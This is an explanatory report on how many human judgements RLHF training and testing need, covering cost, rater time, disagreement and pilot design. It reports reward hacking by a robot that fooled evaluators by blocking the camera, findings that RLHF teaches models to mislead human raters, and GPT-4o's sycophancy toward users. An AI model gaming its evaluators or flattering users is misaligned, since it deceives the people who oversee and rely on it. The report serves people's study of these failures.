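# How many human judgements are needed to train or test an AI model: cost, effort and disagreement

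## Why human judgement has to be approximated from few answers

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use human judgement to train and test them. During training, people indicate which of a model's outputs they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people liked. During testing, people compare the outputs of two models to determine which does better. Some tasks need no human judge, since a program can check an arithmetic answer or run a piece of code. But a summary, a story or a piece of advice succeeds if the right people would think well of it, and that standard is very hard to write down as a formula.

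Every judgement costs money and takes mental effort, and people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. A team collecting judgements can never afford to ask about everything, so it has to decide how many to buy and whom to ask.

### Too many outputs to judge

In reinforcement learning, a common method for this stage of training, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a training run in which the model writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts at every step, so 1,024 outputs must be scored before the next step. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to check one answer about a long passage. At that pace, scoring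 one step's outputs would take about 51 hours of human work, and a run has many steps.

The standard solution is a reward model, a second model that learns from a sample of human answers to predict how people would judge an output, and then scores all the outputs that no person sees. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives cost as the reason for using a reward model, since developers still want the reward to reflect human preferences but want to ask people less often.

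*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual method. Engineers take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that returns a single number. They train this network, called the reward model, so that its scores agree as closely as possible with the human answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce outputs that score highly. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point, because optimisation tends to find outputs that an imperfect reward model overrates.

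A trained reward model can judge outputs faster than any group of people could. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used one to compare every pair of outputs that its model wrote for the same prompt; with eight outputs, that would mean 28 comparisons per prompt. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the human answers, without a reward model. This takes less computing but still requires people to supply the answers.

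### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

In this report, an item is one thing a person is asked to judge, such as a prompt with two model answers. A rater is a person who judges items, and a label is one rater's recorded answer on one item. A label can be a rating, which scores a single output, or a comparison, which picks the better of two outputs.

Training data mostly consist of comparisons, so something has to turn "this one is better" into a score. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score and makes the chance of preferring one output rise with the difference between the two scores, along an S-shaped curve:

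P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Suppose the first output has a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4. For this difference of 0.8, the formula gives a 69% chance that a rater prefers the first. The chance would be 50% if the scores were equal and 98% if the first were higher by 4. Fitting a reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. If the rater preferred the first output, the penalty is −ln(0.69), or 0.37. If the rater preferred the second, the penalty is −ln(0.31), or 1.17, and the fitting procedure moves the two scores closer together.

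The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would predict the same choices as any other pair 0.8 apart. As Liu and colleagues point out, this means comparisons can show that one output is better than another, but not whether either is good in an absolute sense. A team that needs to know whether an answer is safe enough to publish has to ask a different question.

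### Where the approach came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the underlying problem in *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on Arbital, a former website for explanatory writing. He observed that in image classification, researchers can label a collection of pictures once and use it to train any number of models. This stops working when the aim is a system that makes decisions people would rate highly. If the range of possible outputs is large, each new system produces outputs that nobody has rated, so ratings of the last system's outputs are of little use. The same happens within one training run, because the system's outputs change as it learns.

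Christiano objected to having people write example answers once and training every system to copy them, because this treats any answer unlike the human one as worthless, however good it is. It also makes the system answer as a person would, even where a different approach would be better, such as admitting that it doesn't know some common-sense fact instead of guessing.

The essay proposed three remedies. The first was to train an evaluator, alongside the system, to predict people's ratings, as a reward model does. The second was active learning, which asks people to judge the cases the system is likely to learn the most from. The third was semi-supervised learning, which combines scarce human feedback with plentiful existing data. Christiano was unsure whether the evaluator should produce scores or comparisons, but saw one advantage in comparisons. Raters' standards rise as a system improves,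 so a scale of scores would need constant readjustment.

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the learned evaluator in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and asked which clip was better. They then trained a network to predict a reward from the answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula and assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The robot trained on the predicted reward while the raters compared new clips.

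In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience over the same period. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The Atari games went less well. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

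The experiments also confirmed the essay's concern about old feedback. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The difficulty remains today. Nathan Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the two main challenges with preference data are the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need to collect it on outputs from the model being trained.

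Human judgements now take longer than they did in 2017, when raters needed three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips. Nobody can properly compare two legal summaries that quickly.

### Whose judgement, and under what conditions

There was little doubt about what the 900 answers on the backflip were meant to approximate, because the researchers could recognise a backflip. This was harder with another robot in the same project, which was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. The same people then gave different answers to the same question because they could see the scene more accurately.

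The target function, meaning the human judgement to be approximated, therefore has to be defined as what a specified person or group would answer on each item under stated conditions. For a comparison between outputs A and B, its value on an item is "A" or "B". For a group, the definition also has to include a rule for combining the members' answers, such as taking the majority vote or recording the share who prefer A. These people will never be asked about most items, so the labels are a sample from which to infer what they would have answered.

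Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a rental contract and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent mid-year. Answer A is confident and well laid out, but it says no and cites a clause that does not exist. Answer B is plainer, says yes with two months' notice, and cites the right clause. A rater with one minute and no time to open the contract picks A because it looks better. A careful panel of three housing lawyers, with the contract and no time limit, picks B. In a representative sample of the public, reading as people usually read, perhaps 55% prefer A, and that percentage may itself be the quantity to estimate. These are three target functions with different values on the same item, and none is a mistaken version of another until somebody decides which one the work is for. A company that wants to predict what customers will click on has good reason to want the public's answer, but the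 tenant needs the panel's.

Groups whose judgement a team might want to approximate can differ widely. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), readers compared short literary excerpts by trained writers with excerpts that AI models wrote from instructions and examples. For 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing, the odds of choosing the AI text for its quality were 0.13 times the odds of choosing the human one. For 516 college-educated general readers, they were 1.82 times. A team that used the general readers to stand in for those with graduate training would have reached the opposite conclusion, and adding more general readers would only have made the team more confident in it. The team also couldn't have corrected for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap wasn't constant. After the researchers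 trained a model further on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI text.

Time limits also change which judgement is being approximated. Wen and colleagues distinguish the judgement of untimed experts, the judgement of individuals under time pressure, and the reward model that imitates those individuals. In their reading task, raters with three minutes disagreed with the untimed verdict on 41–43% of answers, even before RLHF.

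The choice of target also determines what counts as an error. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks whose judgement the labels represent. If raters are extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, a rater who departs from that judgement is wrong, and the designers can overrule the label. If raters supply evidence about a fact, they need relevant expertise. If they represent the public, their disagreement is part of what the team set out to measure, and filtering out dissenters removes it. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened raters for agreement with themselves. By contrast, an Anthropic team mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne's more practical worry is that if the instructions don't specify the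 raters' role, some will guess at company policy while others give their own opinion, and the labels won't approximate any single target.

How much this matters depends on the subject. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's written rules, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the remaining 20% must come from people disagreeing with each other, so it doesn't measure only how much the public differs from the company.

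The problem is harder when there is no stable answer to approximate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and answer differently when asked again. They accept that many judgements of clear differences in quality are sound, but are concerned about value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. For those questions, a team may have to define its target as an average over several occasions, and may find that the average means very little.

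### Variance and bias

Once the target is fixed, labels can miss it in two ways. Variance is the scatter of the answers around their own average; bias is the distance between that average and the target. For the average of n independent ratings of one item,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose the panel of lawyers would score the confident but wrong answer 4 out of 10, while hurried raters score it 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. One hurried rating has an expected squared error of 4² + 2², which is 20. Averaging 25 ratings reduces this to 16.16, and averaging a million would reduce it to about 16. Paying for more ratings gives a more precise estimate of the hurried raters' average, but it doesn't reduce the 4-point gap between that average and the lawyers' score.

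The effect is stronger with comparisons. The flip rate, written e, is the probability that a two-way label differs from the target function's answer. If each hurried rater independently matches the panel 65% of the time on an item (e = 0.35), a majority of five matches it 76% of the time and a majority of 25 about 94%. But adding votes makes a match less likely on an item like the rental contract, where a feature of the answer misleads 65% of hurried raters. A single rater then matches the panel 35% of the time, a majority of five 24%, and a majority of 25 just 6%.

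An overall match rate of 65% could mean either that raters have a 65% chance of being right on every item, or that they are always right on 65% of items and always wrong on the rest. In the second case, asking another rater about the same item adds no information.

OpenAI encountered a bias of this kind in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training reward, and that such clicks can favour agreeable answers. Small-scale tests with users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company followed the users' signals and released the update, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. Collecting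 more clicks would not have revealed it, because they would have had the same bias.

Careless or unstable answers can also be biased. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some close votes would change by chance alone, but the researchers also found that the inconsistency was skewed in a particular direction, which pure noise would not be.

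### A running example

A team has $50,000 and two models, A and B. It wants to estimate B's win rate over A, which is the share of items on which a careful panel would prefer B's output. The estimate should fall within 2 percentage points of the true figure at 95% confidence, meaning that if the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the estimates would be that close.

In this example, where all the figures are invented, the team can buy two kinds of answer. A quick answer costs $1 and matches the panel 65% of the time, so its flip rate is 0.35. A careful answer costs $5 and matches the panel 80% of the time, so its flip rate is 0.20. Preparing an item means choosing a prompt and generating an output from each model, which costs $1 however many people judge the item. With one answer per item, the budget covers 25,000 quick answers or 8,333 careful ones.

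One assumption is that raters' errors are independent, so one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make a second rater's mistake more likely. Another is that errors favour neither model, so a rater is as likely to disagree with the panel when it prefers model A as when it prefers model B. The rental contract shows that the first assumption is optimistic, and the clicks on GPT-4o cast doubt on the second.

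Even these simple errors distort the raw count. If the panel would prefer B on 60% of items, quick raters will choose B on only 53% of them (0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35), and careful raters on 56%. Errors in both directions move any win rate towards 50%, and collecting more labels does not remove this bias. The team can correct for it only because it knows the flip rates, which in practice it would have to measure first.

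## Choosing the question and costing one answer

In the running example, a quick answer cost $1 and a careful one $5. A real team has to work out these costs itself, and the largest part is usually pay for the time a person spends reading.

### Building up the price

Suppose a rater reads a 50-word prompt and two 300-word answers, then takes 45 seconds to decide which answer is better and 15 to record the choice. *Howzat?* (2024), a study in which educators compared hints for novice programmers, puts the average reading speed for non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the 650 words takes 164 seconds, and the whole judgement takes 224. At $50 an hour, one judgement costs $3.11.

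The team also pays for work it doesn't use directly. If a second person repeats one answer in ten as a check, the cost rises to $3.42. If the team then throws away 15% of the answers, the other 85% have to carry the whole bill, and each costs $4.02. As a formula:

cost per usable answer = wage × time × (1 + share checked) / (1 − share discarded)

A vendor's fee and the item cost ($1 in the running example for preparing each item) are extra. With these included, one answer costs about $5, and three answers to the same item cost about $13.

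Reading takes up 73% of the rater's time in this example, so a question that is easier to answer can save at most the other 27%. A second question about the same text adds little to the cost, because the rater has already read it.

### Wages and times in 2026

The median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour in early December 2026, and rates typically ranged from $35 to $150. These figures come from 3,262 rates summarised by a job board in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026). Some offers fall far outside that range. One listing on the same board, open to people in most countries, pays $6 to $10 an hour (*Data Annotator at micro1, $6–$10/hr*), while *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

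Pay for the same professions also varies by platform. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another on the same day. All these figures are offers to workers, so a developer that hires through a platform will pay more.

Some teams pay a flat fee for each piece of work, which lets graders earn more per hour by hurrying. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers paid people with a master's degree or PhD $15 to grade five essays, or $3 an essay, plus a chance of a $10 bonus. Three or four people graded each essay, so the scores for one essay cost $9 to $12 before bonuses and platform fees. At $50 an hour, $3 would pay for less than four minutes of grading, and each grader had to give an overall score and five others.

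The time needed for each judgement varies even more than wages. Participants in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) took 10.7 seconds on average to compare paintings. For *EstLLM* (2026), a project on Estonian-language models, students compared pairs of two-turn conversations on fluency, grammar and instruction following. A batch of 24 pairs took a median of 2 hours 24 minutes, or six minutes a pair. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues measured 419 seconds for comparing two long answers to a hard question about a document. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts averaged over an hour per comparison.

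| Judgement | Time | At $10 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*) | 10.7 seconds | $0.03 | $0.15 | $0.45 |
| Two short conversations (*EstLLM*) | 6 minutes | $1.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Two long answers about a document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 7 minutes | $1.16 | $5.82 | $17.46 |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | Over an hour | Over $10 | Over $50 | Over $150 |

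The costs in the table are the times multiplied by round hourly rates, and they cover wages only. At the median advertised rate, the running example's $5 pays for six minutes of work and its $1 pays for 72 seconds.

*Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a plan for testing whether language models treat Iraq's social groups evenly, includes a complete budget. Each model produces 600 responses that people must judge. With twelve models and two raters per response, that makes 14,400 judgements, which take 576 hours at 25 an hour.

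The paper gives no wage, but at $50 an hour the bill would be $28,800. That figure depends heavily on the assumed pace. If raters managed only ten judgements an hour, as the Estonian students did, the same plan would take 1,440 hours and cost $72,000. Timing a few dozen real judgements before signing a contract is a cheap way to avoid underestimating the bill.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily fix the number of hours first and then choose samples that fit. They also decide in advance what they would cut. Asking the models some prompts twice instead of three times would reduce the work to about 490 hours. A smaller calibration sample would reduce it to 432 hours, and testing ten models instead of twelve would reduce it to 360.

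### Discarded batches and item preparation

The 15% discard rate in the worked example may be optimistic for a first purchase. Lambert's textbook describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers throw away more of the early batches because they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. Lambert gives no figure for the loss, but if the six batches were the same size and a buyer discarded half of each of the first two, it would keep five-sixths of the data and pay 20% more per usable label than if it had kept everything.

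Timing adds to the waste. Vendors schedule their raters weeks ahead, so a team whose model isn't ready can't easily postpone delivery. If its training software can't take in each batch as it arrives, the data become outdated. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contribute to a final model.

Teams also discard answers when raters disagree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a vendor that had three to five people compare each pair of responses. The researchers dropped 10% of the pairs because the raters' answers were too far apart, and another 22% because the average answer showed no preference. They kept 7,118 pairs and paid for roughly four to seven labels per pair kept. A team measuring public opinion would have kept the divided pairs too.

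Preparing the items can cost almost nothing, or more than collecting the answers. CH-Wang and colleagues had language models write both the questions and the responses, at a negligible cost next to the human work. Alseelawi and Aljumaily needed people to write sets of Arabic prompts that differed only in the social group they mentioned. When the lead author reviewed the first 25 sets, 24 needed correction. Three sets included instructions to be balanced or to give equal depth, which was the behaviour being tested.

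### Comparisons and ratings

Participants in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* took 27.3 seconds to rate a painting, two and a half times as long as to make a comparison. Collecting five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take about 38 hours, and five comparisons for each about 15. But a comparison conveys less information than a rating, and the study needed ten comparisons per painting for comparable performance. That would take 30 hours, which reduces the time saved from 61% to 21%. The study had only seven participants.

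Comparisons can lose their speed advantage when the material takes time to read. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed eight people judging how well captions described pictures. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption, and comparisons weren't significantly faster. Long chatbot answers are probably more like the captions than the paintings. At 238 words a minute, rating a 300-word answer to a 50-word prompt takes 88 seconds of reading. Comparing two such answers takes 164 seconds, or 82 per answer.

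Showing annotators several outputs at once reduces the time they spend understanding the prompt for each output, up to a point. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators scored machine translations of the same text either alone or side by side. The average time per translation fell when they went from one translation to two, but did not fall further with three or four. Three at a time gave the best combination of speed and consistency. The annotators' own estimates of how many they could handle ranged from two to four.

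The cost also depends on how detailed each judgement is. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking translations side by side costs about a third less than marking and classifying every error. But ranking doesn't identify the errors, so it doesn't suit a team that needs to know which ones to fix.

Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the five-point scale was too coarse to register those differences.

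For training, choosing between ratings and comparisons made little difference. A reward model that learned from helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. The best one that learned from comparisons alone scored 92.7%. Training on the ratings first and then the comparisons raised the score to 93.7%. A rater who compares two answers has to read both, so it is often worthwhile to ask for a rating of each as well.

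### Finer scales

Many teams ask annotators how much better the preferred output is. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, annotators used a five-point scale, on which either output could be "much better" or "slightly better", or the two could tie. Using all five points to calculate win rates didn't change how the models ranked, but the researchers found that the scale helped annotators feel confident in their answers.

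The extra detail also often goes unused in training. Lambert describes how Anthropic's early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to "A" or "B" before training the reward model. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of keeping the information, using three degrees of preference in each direction. The first multiplied the penalty for a wrong prediction by the stated strength, so a strong preference counted three times as much as a slight one. This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. The second method required a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger, and it did no better than ignoring strength.

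Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked whether finer scales reduce the number of people a team needs. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. They used answers from some of the group to predict how the answers of 19 others would be distributed. One method blended the observed distribution with a typical one, and the other was a neural network that learned how each person's answers related to everyone else's.

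With the 11-point answers, the network needed 54% fewer people to match the simple method. With the same answers merged into five points, it needed 44% fewer, and with two points only slightly fewer, about 17 people instead of 18. The researchers think this is because some people are habitually harsh or generous. A score of −5 from someone who often gives −5 means less than the same score from someone who rarely does, and yes-or-no answers don't capture that difference.

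This is good evidence that finer answers contain usable information, but it doesn't show that they are cheaper to collect. Everyone answered on the 11-point scale, so the experiment couldn't test whether a simpler question would be quicker to answer. The network also needs many answers to train on, so in the researchers' example of 10,000 questions on a five-point scale, using 29% fewer people per question reduces the total number of answers by only 20%.

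Whether to allow ties is a related choice. Wang and colleagues left out the tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences, though they could still mark both responses as invalid. Forcing a choice makes sense when small differences matter, but otherwise it makes people work hardest on the items where their answers are least informative.

### Asking for reasons

Once someone has read two long answers, explaining the choice between them can add little time. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, four annotators compared pairs of long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than a plain comparison.

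The researchers used the highlights to create more training data. A small language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers counted each new version as better than the one before. This produced 1,303 pairs of better and worse versions from 277 annotated answers. Human judges then compared the outputs of the trained models. Training on the successive rewrites earned a score of 1634 on the chess-derived Elo scale, against 1465 for training on plain comparisons. A gap of 169 points normally means winning about 73% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points.

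Training only on each original answer and its final rewrite reached 1612, so most of this gain didn't come from having more pairs. The rewriting itself may explain much of it, and the researchers warn against treating the number of pairs as a measure of information.

Wang and colleagues found written explanations less useful. Their model trained to write out an annotator's justification before naming the better response scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a version trained to name only the better response scored 90.0%. The researchers note that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked, so a more structured format might do better. Explanations are also useful for the team to read. In the rental contract example, a rater's reason would show whether they had opened the contract.

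In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) tested a similar idea on three simulated robots, with a budget of 700 comparisons. The rater, a computer program, chose the better clip and marked which moments in each clip had mattered for the choice. It found these moments by analysing an already trained robot. When the feedback was free of errors, average performance improved on all three tasks, but the gain exceeded the statistical uncertainty only for a one-legged hopping robot. The experiment suggests that such explanations could speed up learning, but it can't show how tiring people would find it to give them.

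The order of the questions can change the answer. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), people listened to two synthetic voices and chose the better one. The software locked that choice before it showed them questions about six specific qualities, so that they wouldn't adjust it to fit their later answers. A team that wants immediate impressions should probably do the same, while one that wants considered verdicts may prefer to put the detailed questions first.

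### How effort buys accuracy

The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, relates the time a person spends deciding to the chance of a correct answer. It assumes that the person gradually adds up noisy evidence about which output is better. On average, the total moves towards the better output at a speed v, which is higher when the outputs differ more in quality. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold, +a for one output or −a for the other. A more cautious person has a larger a.

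Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version in which the noise has a fixed size of one unit. It gives two formulas:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean deciding time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. When the outputs are equally good, v is zero, accuracy is 50% and the mean deciding time is a².

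| Speed of evidence (v) | Threshold (a) | Accuracy | Mean deciding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 95% | 5.43 |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |

When v is 0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points of accuracy but makes decisions take 3.3 times as long. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 7 points. A rater's time is least useful when the two outputs are equally good. With a threshold of 2, the rater spends 4 time units on such a pair, longer than on the harder of the two real differences in the table, and is equally likely to choose either output.

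The running example's raters fit this pattern fairly well. Under this pattern, a rater would need about 4.5 times as long to decide in order to match the panel 80% of the time instead of 65% on equally difficult items. In the example, the careful answer costs five times as much as the quick one.

But raters are paid for reading as well as deciding. Suppose one time unit lasts 20 seconds and reading takes 164 seconds. Moving from 73% to 88% accuracy then raises the total from 182 to 225 seconds, an increase of 23%. The increase is this small only if the rater reads the text properly even when answering quickly. If the quick answers came from skipping most of the text, the increase would be much larger. Whether the extra accuracy is worth paying for also depends on how many answers the team needs.

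The accuracy formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2av in place of the difference between the two hidden scores. Those scores therefore reflect the raters' caution as well as the quality of the outputs. If two groups of raters see the same difference in quality but one group hurries, that group's answers will be less consistent and its fitted scores will be closer together.

"Accuracy" here means choosing the output that the evidence favours, which may not be the one the target function favours. In the rental contract example, the confident layout pushes hurried readers towards the wrong answer. If v towards the right answer is −0.5, a rater with a threshold of 1 chooses correctly 27% of the time, and one with a threshold of 2 only 12%, because thinking harder about the same misleading impression makes an error more likely. To do better, the rater has to open the contract, which changes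 v.

### What response times add

Software can record the time each answer takes at almost no cost, and under the model these times could be valuable. A rater with a threshold of 1 picks the better output 98% of the time at a speed of 2 and about 99.8% of the time at a speed of 3. Telling the two speeds apart from the choices alone would take hundreds of answers, but the mean deciding times, 0.48 and 0.33, differ by almost a third.

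To use this, Li and colleagues code each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average choice by the average deciding time, which gives an estimate of v/a. Quick, consistent answers therefore indicate a strong preference. The researchers tested the method on a linear bandit task, in which a program chooses questions and must name a person's favourite option before its time runs out. The program assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features.

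To test the method, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person in three datasets of real choices and response times. They then used the fitted models to simulate answers instead of asking those people new questions. The method misidentified the favourite less often than one that used choices alone, but the simulated people had exactly the link between speed and preference that the method relies on. In separate tests on artificial data, the method helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

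*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on a weaker assumption. It compares response times only within a group of similar answers, such as those from one rater, because some people are faster than others. The reward model is trained to give a larger score difference to the pairs that the rater judged more quickly. With simulated response times, this method needed 61–83% as many comparisons to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

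Real response times gave no useful information about the strength of preferences in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four people judging each pair. The workers also had to state the strength of each preference, judge separate qualities and justify their choices, and the recorded times probably included some of that work. Using the strength that workers stated raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement between the four workers raised it by 3.0 points, but a team gets that information only if it pays several people to judge the same item.

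A fast answer is also ambiguous, because it may reflect a strong preference or a hurried rater. In the table above, a hurried rater takes 0.24 time units on a difficult comparison and is right 62% of the time. A more careful rater takes 0.48 on an easy one and is right 98% of the time. A method that treats speed as a sign of strong preference would give more weight to the hurried answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be unreliable when crowdworkers aren't paying full attention. Long answers and interruptions cause further errors, so a team using response times should ask one simple question at a time and record the length of the text.

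### Fatigue, hurry and borrowed answers

Response times are more dependable for finding answers that came too quickly. *Howzat?* compared the time that educators spent on each pair of hints with the number of words in it, and concluded that they probably weren't reading most of the hints in full. The researchers also checked for sudden drops in judging time during the session that would have suggested boredom. Overall, they judged that the educators had taken the task seriously, and the educators agreed fairly well on which hints were good. An expert may spot a bad hint in its first line, so skimming isn't always careless, but it would be a serious problem when judging a legal answer whose only error is in the last paragraph.

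Fatigue can affect answers in two ways that call for different remedies. A bored rater may lower the threshold, while a tired one may take in evidence more slowly. In the model, starting from a threshold of a = 1 and an evidence speed of v = 0.5, halving either one reduces accuracy from 73% to 62%. Halving the threshold also cuts the deciding time from 0.92 to 0.24, but halving the evidence speed leaves it almost unchanged at 0.98. A check only for sudden speeding up would therefore miss the tired rater. Repeating a few early items near the end of the session would catch both.

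Long sessions also affect who finishes. In the *EstLLM* study, 74 of the 99 students who signed up completed their batch. If people who finish are more patient than those who drop out, the judgements will over-represent patient people.

A rater who isn't paying attention may favour one position on the screen. In Wang and colleagues' data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, possibly because people remember what they read last, or because stronger models happened to write more of the second responses. Showing the two outputs in random order, as the researchers did for *Command A* and *EstLLM*, prevents this habit from favouring either model, but careless answers still add noise.

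Payment can encourage effort, but it can also distort the scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, essay graders had a better chance of a bonus if their scores resembled those of others grading the same essays. This discourages random scoring, but it also gives a grader with an unusual opinion a reason to report what others are likely to think instead. That makes it a poor incentive if the team wants to measure how opinions differ.

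Raters can also paste both outputs into a chatbot and submit its verdict. The team then pays a person's wage for a model's label, and raters who use the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes. Checking whether raters agree with one another is unlikely to expose this. In *GDPval*, two human experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with the experts on 66%, so a rater who secretly copied that grader would score only about 5 percentage points lower than an honest one. With 100 shared items, chance alone can move a rater's measured agreement by about 9 percentage points in either direction, so the team couldn't reliably detect that gap. A more direct test would be to include some items that popular chatbots are known to judge wrongly.

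## Measuring how much human answers vary

In the running example, quick raters match the panel 65% of the time and careful raters 80%. A real team has to measure these rates instead of assuming them. It also needs to know how much of the disagreement among raters comes from lasting differences between people, and how much from the same person answering differently on different days. The team can measure all of this with a pilot, a small trial before the main purchase, for a few per cent of the budget.

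### Running a pilot

The team draws items at random from the pool it plans to use in the main study, because hand-picked items could be easier or harder than usual. Suppose it draws 100. The pilot then has four parts:

1. Four raters judge each item without seeing one another's answers.
2. The same raters judge 20 of the items again a few days later.
3. The software records who gave each answer, when, and in what order the outputs appeared.
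4. The target panel judges as many of the same items as the team can afford.

At the running example's prices, preparing the items costs $100. Quick raters give 480 answers for $480, and careful raters give 480 for $2,400. The total, excluding the panel's fee, is $2,980, or 6% of the $50,000 budget. If the panel judges all 100 items, the team can estimate a 65% match rate to within about 5 percentage points when raters' mistakes are unrelated, or about 9 points when raters all make mistakes on the same items.

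In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. The delay makes the earlier answer harder to remember. Reversing the order exposes a rater who favours one side of the screen, but a changed rating could also be ordinary inconsistency, so a team might reverse only half of its repeated pairs to help separate the two. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters. In the second round, raters gave these pairs the top similarity score in 15 of 16 judgements.

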